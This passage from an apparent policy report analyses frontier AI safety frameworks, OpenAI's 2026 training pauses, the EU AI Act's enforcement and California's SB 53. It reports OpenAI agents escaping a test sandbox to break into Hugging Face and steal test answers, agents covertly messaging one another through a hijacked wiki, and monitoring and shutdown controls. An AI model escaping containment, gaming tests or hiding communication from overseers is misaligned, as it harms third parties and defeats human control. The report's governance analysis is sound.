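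Suppose the clause had been precise: "If any version of a model breaks into more than 10 of the 40 networks without human help, we will stop training it that day. We will resume only when an outside laboratory confirms that the model cannot reach the internet." The model broke into 14, so the company must stop training it. The managers may still be right about the missing security staff, and they can argue for a higher limit next year, but that argument doesn't allow them to continue training that day.

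The precise clause differs from the loose one in two ways, because it has a number and it applies during training. Separating them gives four possible clauses:

| Wording | When the duty applies | What happens after 14 break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Before release | Training continues |
| Exact limit of 10 | Before release | Training continues, and the company must add safeguards before it releases the model |
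| Vague | During training | The managers decide |
| Exact limit of 10 | During training | Training stops |

An exact numerical threshold would not have stopped training if the duty began only at release. The company could also get around even the strictest clause by raising the limit to 20 the next day or, if the clause had a competitor exception, by pointing to a careless rival.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

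Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The scores measure what the documents commit companies to, so a developer with an excellent document would score well even if its staff were careless, and one that does more than it has promised would score badly. This is still the right test for the charge of vagueness, and their finding that many promises are too vague to check supports the critics.

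The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which reported the weakened pledges to pause, is more useful on how the promises have changed.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six standards from political theory. One standard, accountability, requires that outsiders can see what a company does, question it and impose consequences. On this standard, Rost rates the American regulator of medical devices as strong, the UK AI Security Institute as adequate, the EU AI Act as strained, and the laboratories' voluntary commitments, including the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as failing. The voluntary commitments also fail on three other standards, including whether the people affected can contest a decision. But Rost rates them as strained on the ability to correct mistakes,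 because several laboratories have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests.

Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The study cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. It also overstates its case by describing self-reporting "with no external verification" as the only mechanism, although outside groups had tested some models. Outsiders gained more access in November 2026, when OpenAI began "embedded assessments", in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It should give the public better information, but the assessors cannot punish a company for breaking its own framework. California can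 now seek penalties from a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under state law, though that framework may be separate from the voluntary one.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The companies' best answer to the charge is that OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet after the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

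OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), if the monitoring system raises an alarm about a training run, staff must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

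On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Later that month a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

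These were real sacrifices for a company in a close race, and no law required them. They also show that a threshold can affect training as well as release, since the finding about Astra was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing down in August. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, and the September pause also followed an incident, but a company that stops only after something goes wrong is relying on the first accident being small.

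It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August some of Astra's training and testing continued under stricter security, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that the evidence was still preliminary, or that it had already specified the safeguards. Both arguments are consistent with the framework's wording, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company did less or more than it had promised. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

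OpenAI decided when each pause ended, and it later released Astra. A pause is meant to give a company time to improve its safeguards, so a later release is not in itself a failure. But no outsider had the authority to confirm that the safeguards had improved enough.

### The case for flexible thresholds

Defenders of flexible wording argue that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough to write exact limits. Narayanan and colleagues found no consensus among the five American proposals they compared on which techniques reduce AI risks most effectively. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model past a threshold. The company set the margin at a sixfold increase in scale, but removed that figure in 2024 after finding that its methods could not predict capabilities reliably enough to support it.

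A precise threshold can also be set in the wrong place. In 2023 Anthropic had a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had first described did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. A rigid rule might have forced the company to spend money and staff time on a minor danger instead of a more serious one.

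Strict consequences may make a company less honest. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, argues that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, the company can admit that a risk is high and explain why it is going ahead. This is a good argument for openness, but it is also an admission that commercial pressure might affect the company's judgement, which strengthens the case for having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

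Critics can accept that measurement is immature and still ask for provisional numbers. A developer could set a cautious limit, publish it before testing, and require an outsider's agreement before raising it. Anthropic has shown that it can meet an exact voluntary target. In February 2026 it set a goal to build a method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It reported success in October, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). However, that target helped the company build something and did not require it to stop scaling.

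The developers increasingly want common rules. Anthropic concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), proposes principles for legislation. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds at which every laboratory would have to show that its safeguards work, but has left open where to set the first one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)).

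### Did vagueness cause the scaling?

Companies with vague thresholds kept scaling, but so did companies with no framework, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Competition would probably have pushed all of them to keep scaling whatever their documents contained. Vagueness contributed to the scaling only if, at some point, a clearer rule would have required a company to stop a training run and the company would have complied.

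Anthropic's record suggests that the second condition is harder to meet. Its promise to pause was among the clearest in the industry, but the company withdrew it after coming to think that keeping it might mean falling behind. It did not need to exploit any vague wording to do so. Anthropic maintains that the situation requiring a pause had not yet arisen, so nobody knows what it would have done with a dangerous model while the old rule was still in force.

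A threshold can also work as written without stopping a company from scaling. In November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold mostly obliges Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and publish its reasoning, so its critics were objecting more to what the policy permits than to its vagueness.

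Vague wording probably matters most when a result is close to a threshold. The decision on Claude Opus 4.6 was a close one, although crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case for the model's safety and would not have automatically triggered a pause. On the evidence so far, vague wording seems to contribute less to continued scaling than companies' freedom to change their rules and pressure from rivals.

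Better evidence could change that assessment. Researchers could give a dozen independent experts the same test results and clause, and ask each whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the experts split evenly, the clause would be too vague to settle the question, and the company would be left to decide. If nearly all of them said yes and the company had said no, the fault would lie in the company's judgement rather than the wording. It would also help to know whether companies rewrite exact limits as readily as vague ones when a model gets close.

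Internal records would be the most direct evidence of whether vague thresholds permit scaling. Vagueness would have made a difference if staff had recommended stopping a run and executives had overruled them by reading "significant" or "sufficient" generously, but not if the executives had accepted that the model had crossed the threshold and continued because of a competitor. OpenAI's embedded assessors may be able to find out, since their agreement provides for discussions with employees.

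## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. This duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Act states the duty in a few lines, and a much longer code of practice explains how to meet it, which makes this the leading case of co-regulation for frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to developers but had not fined any of them.

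### From computing power to a legal duty

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts CVs or marks exams (European Commission, *AI Act*). National authorities enforce most of those rules, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces the separate rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this split a hybrid model.

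Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Further duties apply if the model has systemic risk, which the law establishes in stages:

1. Definition. A systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that use the model.
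2. Presumption. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).
3. Notification. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.
4. Designation. The Commission can also add a model that took less computing power, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

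Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, it takes 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

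The presumption stops developers from deciding for themselves whether a model is covered, as they can under voluntary arrangements. In 2025, for example, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company whose model exceeds the threshold now has to make that argument to the Commission.

Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour
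- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

None of these duties is quantified. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how low a risk has to be, so on this point the statute is no more precise than the companies' own frameworks. Legislators left the detail to the code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory can rely on it to show compliance until formal European standards exist. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does.

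### How the code was written

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write the code. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. About 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller businesses, researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups, joined the process in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took comments on each. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the member states then approved it.

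Participants could comment but not vote, and none of the chairs worked for a developer, so companies had less formal control over the code than over the Partnership on AI's guidance. But an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter, concluded that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the code. The developers had their own workshops, and nearly half of the organisations invited to them were American companies. About 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses could take part less fully and learned little about what happened in the workshops. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers.

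The list of systemic risks became narrower during drafting, although access does not prove influence. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the final code does not. This is consistent with the campaigners' account, but also with a simpler one, that the chairs thought discrimination was a problem of AI in general. The legal definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models. The separate workshops also had a practical justification, because only developers could explain how a proposed test would fit into a training run. The Commission could have answered much of the criticism by publishing full minutes.

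### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some substance, since the code generally requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, while Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who should do it. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the code is left with the Act's much vaguer wording. Meta may have preferred that wording, since it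 is harder for a regulator to prove that a company failed to "mitigate" a risk than that it missed a step it had promised to take. The Commission tried to offset that advantage by warning companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the copyright chapter was an overreach and that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation. It must therefore meet its transparency and copyright duties in some other way. For severe risks, xAI has accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta is the only one of the best-known American developers outside them.

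### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory writes a safety framework, much as the companies promised to do in Seoul, and gives it to the AI Office. For each model with systemic risk, it then goes through these steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, including threats to fundamental rights.
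2. Analyse them. The developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It must use independent evaluators as well as its own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.
3. Compare the results with risk tiers. The developer defines the tiers itself. For the four compulsory risks they must describe capabilities, they must be measurable, and at least one tier must lie above the present model.
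4. Decide. The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.
5. Report. The AI Office receives a report on the model with the developer's reasons, normally by the time of release.

The fourth step resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, and it also leaves the developer to decide which risks are too high. Suppose a company sets three tiers for cyberattacks. At the first, a model can exploit known flaws in poorly protected networks. At the second, it can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and at the third it can do the same to a national power grid. The company considers the second tier acceptable if staff screen customers and monitor their use, so it releases a new model that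 reaches that tier. A more cautious rival might use the same tiers and consider the second unacceptable. Both could be following the code, because it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

Binding law has therefore inherited the central vagueness of the voluntary frameworks, but it narrows developers' freedom in other ways. A company cannot drop one of the four risks just because it has lost interest. OpenAI and Anthropic must still assess the risks they dropped from their voluntary frameworks, such as persuasion and nuclear weapons. A company can raise a tier after a bad test result, but it must tell the AI Office what it changed and why, and the regulator can reject its reasons.

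The code's most exact requirements are its deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Official guidance is slowly clarifying some of the vaguer parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It explains four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance) and adds a detailed checklist. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the Act combines high obligation and strong delegation with low precision, as Europe's early competition rules did. However, the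 AI Office has only begun to make the decisions that could add precision.

### The powers in force since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate in sequence, and fines support all of them:

- Information (Article 91). The AI Office can demand technical documents, safety reports and other material. A company that refuses can be liable to a fine for that alone, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.
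- Evaluation (Article 92). If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access for this purpose.
- Measures (Article 93). The Commission can require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

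Before ordering a measure, the Commission can open a dialogue in which the company offers to fix the problem. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A voluntary commitment can thus become enforceable within weeks, without a new law.

Others can prompt the AI Office to act. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, national authorities can ask the Commission to enforce the rules, the Scientific Panel can warn of risks, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. Whistleblowers who work with developers can use a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Officials may also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

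The AI Office is small for this job. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In the months before August, the Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The power to demand access should help with this, but not with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A recall order to the developer of such a model will not remove the copies that thousands of people may already have.

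Foreign pressure may also make the Commission cautious. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

### How officials learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Agents running on the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

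Hugging Face detected the attack and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had already suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

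Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The remark became a common argument for using the new powers early. It describes what Parliament and the public knew more accurately than what the regulator knew. Herbosch, who sits on the Scientific Panel, and Hannes Bastians note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. But the Act does not require the Office to tell the public what it hears, so a company's blog may well remain the first public source.

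Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of similar ones, because the duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market. Sol was already available, but OpenAI said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident.

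Lawyers also argue more broadly that the whole episode falls outside the Act. The text gives them good support, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 also requires developers of released models to mitigate risks that come from "development". The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this looks less useful to the Commission because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, not an escape. Company frameworks have the same weakness when most of their duties begin at release, and a court may eventually have to decide how far the Act avoids it.

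### The first formal requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, but the Office now assumed that developers had used the year since August 2025 to prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or comply in another way. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

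On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

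OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their models' intrusions into other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and then used its formal power. The British parliamentarians who questioned Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 had no comparable formal power.

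A separate case showed how much the Office depends on companies to notice and report incidents. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that such reports "are not just a tick-box" but would not say when OpenAI's had arrived, so the public cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

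It is also unclear whether the code's deadlines applied. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the takeover does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. Yet when agents find a hidden way to communicate, it is an obvious warning sign of loss of control. Companies may need encouragement to report such cases even when they seem harmless. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has tried to encourage reporting by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

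In November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip into January (summarised by Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has so far used the law to obtain answers that the companies did not volunteer, but nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether the law has made any model safer.

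### Is the law too slow, too dated or too costly?

The complaint that law is slow is largely true of the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine a model developer until more than five years later, whereas the White House accord took one meeting. In July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face intrusion came days before the Commission could impose fines.

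The EU has since delayed parts of the law. Under the original timetable, set out by the Council of the EU, most rules on high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026 or August 2027. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Member states were also late. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would act as their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

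The rules for frontier models, however, were not delayed. The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)), and the May deal on the package even strengthened the AI Office (The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026)). This is probably partly because these rules needed a single regulator and a code that a small group could write in ten months, whereas the rules for high-risk systems needed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries. Co-regulation was therefore faster than the rest of the Act, though still far slower than a pledge.

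The criticism that laws age badly applies to some parts of the Act but not others. The usual example is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which counts only the computing power used in training. The drafters expected this threshold to become outdated, and the Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament or designate a model that falls below it. The Act's focus on release has aged worse, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, and the Commission cannot amend the exemption for testing by itself.

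The duties on systemic risk fall on companies that can afford to train a frontier model. Tests and reports add little to that cost, though a delayed release could add more. A small firm that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The objection that the Act burdens firms is stronger for high-risk systems, where a modest-sized company selling recruitment software faces detailed requirements. The Omnibus gives the most relief for these systems, delaying the requirements and extending lighter rules to more medium-sized companies, but the delay also leaves job applicants waiting longer for protection.

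### Principles before detailed rules

Vague duties may be sensible at first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to write a legal requirement. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might specify the exact protocol for testing them. Principles adapt better, whereas rules can soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. But rules are easier and cheaper to enforce, and they give developers more certainty about what the law demands.

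They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. A few requirements could be rules from the start, and the law should probably become more rule-based as knowledge improves. The EU has roughly followed this course, with broad duties on risk and exact deadlines for reporting incidents. This is no coincidence, since Markus Anderljung, one of the main authors, was a vice-chair for the code and now sits on the Scientific Panel.

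Schuett and colleagues say their argument depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They concede that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

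The last assumption is the doubtful one in Brussels. To judge whether a developer's tiers and safeguards are good enough, officials need the model, the test results and people who understand both. The AI Office has only a few dozen safety staff and has had trouble getting access, so it may end up accepting most of what developers tell it. The principle would then work much like a voluntary framework. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active use of the new powers, suggests concentrating the staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This would help, because overseeing five developers closely is a much smaller task than overseeing every signatory.

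The Hugging Face intrusion also suggests that a detailed rule might already be justified for tests of hacking ability. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, but a developer can dispute what counts as adequate. A rule could instead forbid these tests on any computer with a route to the internet, unless staff are monitoring the test and can stop it immediately. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. The rule alone would not have prevented the intrusion, because the OpenAI agents found a route that their developer did not know about. The rule might also obstruct useful tests that need live websites. The AI Office could put it in guidance first and revise it after a year of inspections, which is roughly the progression that Schuett and colleagues have in mind.

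## State laws, federal bills and consumer law in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act. Its binding rules for frontier models come from the states, especially California. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework of their own design. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far, and officials responding to the incidents of 2026 have relied more on older laws against misleading or endangering the public. Three proposals in Congress would go further and let the federal government block a dangerous model.

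### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 followed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required safety tests on some models before release, and OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

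*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained one of the best models would not count as large if it had almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents, but the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

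Unlike the EU, California puts numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
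- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's voluntary threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A framework that covered only disasters on that scale would not satisfy California's law. However, the law gives numbers only for how large a harm must be, not how likely, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000.

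### A promise the company writes and the state enforces

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. It makes the company answer those questions and then holds it to the answers:

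1. The company publishes its framework and reviews it at least once a year.
2. By the time it releases a new model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
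4. If it makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
5. If it breaks the framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The second step settles whether releasing a model as "experimental" counts as deploying it, a question the Seoul commitments left open in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for people whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that opened a model to hundreds of millions of users and called it experimental would struggle to qualify for that exception, and would be in breach if it published its safety report three weeks later.

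By Abbott and colleagues' criteria, SB 53 has high obligation and courts can interpret it, but the company decides how precise most of it is.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose two developers publish frameworks. The first promises not to release any model that helps novices complete more than 30% of a set of virus-growing tasks unless an outside laboratory has approved the safeguards. The second promises to "apply appropriate safeguards to models with elevated biological risk". Each then releases a model that helps novices complete 40% of the tasks, with safeguards that only its own staff have tested. The first developer has broken the law and the second probably has not, although they did the same thing, so the first developer's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the second's wording.

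Before SB 53, a company that broke a precise promise in its framework risked embarrassment. Now it also risks a lawsuit, while a vague promise is almost as safe as before. This is a weakness in the law's design, because it was meant to make frameworks reliable but could lead companies to make them less informative.

Several provisions discourage vague thresholds. The framework has to address all ten subjects, and failing to publish a "compliant" document is itself a violation, so a developer could not leave out its thresholds. A company that replaced a number with an adjective would probably have to publish a justification, which would let critics see the change. Developers that have signed the EU's code must also give the AI Office measurable risk tiers for the four compulsory risks, so they already have to do much of the work of defining precise thresholds. But none of this forces a company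 to put an exact limit in its Californian framework, and an attorney general would find it hard to prove that a vague threshold does not count as a threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI may keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary frameworks partly to limit their exposure, though SB 53's different definition of catastrophic risk is another reason. The separation may not fully protect them, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

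An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The start date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. An auditor could have reported publicly that a developer's promise was too vague to audit, though it could not have made the promise more precise.

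### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, which had earlier graded companies on the Seoul commitments, pointed out that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

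OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

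The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for working alone, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always intended. But the case shows how ambiguity can help a company under this kind of law, since OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it when the time came to keep it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. The good-faith defence might not fully protect OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. A court might have to decide what the framework meant and whether it was the document the law enforces.

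The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, there was still no public sign of a penalty or lawsuit over the release.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

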